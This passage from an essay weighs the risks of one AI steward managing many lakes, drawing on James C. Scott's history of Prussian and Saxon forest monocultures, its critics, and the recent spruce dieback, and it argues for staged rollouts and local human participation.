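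The last difference is the steward's speed and reach. An agency sets duck quotas once a year. An AI steward could move the gate a thousand times before the plants had responded to the first change, so acting faster wouldn't help it learn faster. It could also run hundreds of lakes at once. Suppose five agencies each run one lake, and each has a one in ten chance of making a particular mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five make it is one in 100,000. If one steward with the same chance of error runs all five lakes in the same way, the chance is one in ten, and there is no differently managed lake for comparison. Owners can reduce this risk by starting each new version of the steward on a few lakes and leaving some lakes to people. They would lose part of the saving that made the steward attractive, and they would need exceptions for cases like the mussels, which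 require a fast response.

### The forest that was easy to count

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials in Prussia and Saxony took charge of their forests in the late eighteenth century to get a steady income from timber. Foresters calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, then replaced mixed woods with straight rows of same-age spruce to make the forest fit the calculation. Villagers lost grazing, food, firewood and medicines, which the foresters had left out of the calculation.

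The first crop did very well. Scott attributes this to the soil that the old forest had built up, and reports that the second crop often did much worse, with losses of 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of spruce. The trouble took about a century to become clear. Foresters then tried to put back some of what they had removed, with nest boxes in place of hollow trees and ant colonies that schoolchildren helped tend. Scott tells a similar story about cities. By 1980, three-quarters of the people of Brasília, a capital that planners had designed from nothing, lived in settlements that weren't in the plan.

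Critics have objected to several parts of this account. The anthropologist Fernando Coronil (2001) argued that Scott blames the state for what markets also do, and the foresters were in fact growing timber to sell. Villagers had also cut, grazed and raked many of the old woods until the soil was poor and conifers were among the few trees that would grow there, so a healthy mixed forest is the wrong counterfactual for those places. The decline wasn't universal. Hans Pretzsch and colleagues (2014) used plots in central Europe with records going back to 1870, and found that stands of spruce and beech were growing faster than they had in 1960, probably because of warmth and nitrogen. German foresters also noticed the problem themselves, and Karl Gayer was arguing for mixed forest in 1886.

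These objections weaken the claim that spruce ruined the soil everywhere more than they weaken the claim that a uniform forest is risky. Drought and bark beetles have killed large areas of German spruce since 2018, and Almeida and colleagues describe spruce in Austria's Rosalia Mountains that once suited the cool, wet climate and now does badly on warmer, drier sites. A forester in 1850 could hardly have predicted that, but the success of a mixed forest would have depended less on predicting it.

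Those officials simplified the forest partly because a clerk could handle only a few columns of figures. An AI steward that uses a language model can read interviews, diaries and complaints as they are, so it might have known about the villagers' medicines. However, Scott also writes about practical knowledge that people have never written down, and a steward would miss that unless it worked with the people who have it. It may also have no reason to use what it has read if its owners still judge it on timber.

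Scott ends by advising planners to take small steps, favour reversible ones, plan on surprises and plan on human inventiveness. The lake's mandate follows the first three fairly well but the fourth badly, because it includes the townspeople only as voters and beach users. Another clause could let any resident add a measurement to the yearly report, or take over a stretch of shore and try something the steward hasn't thought of.
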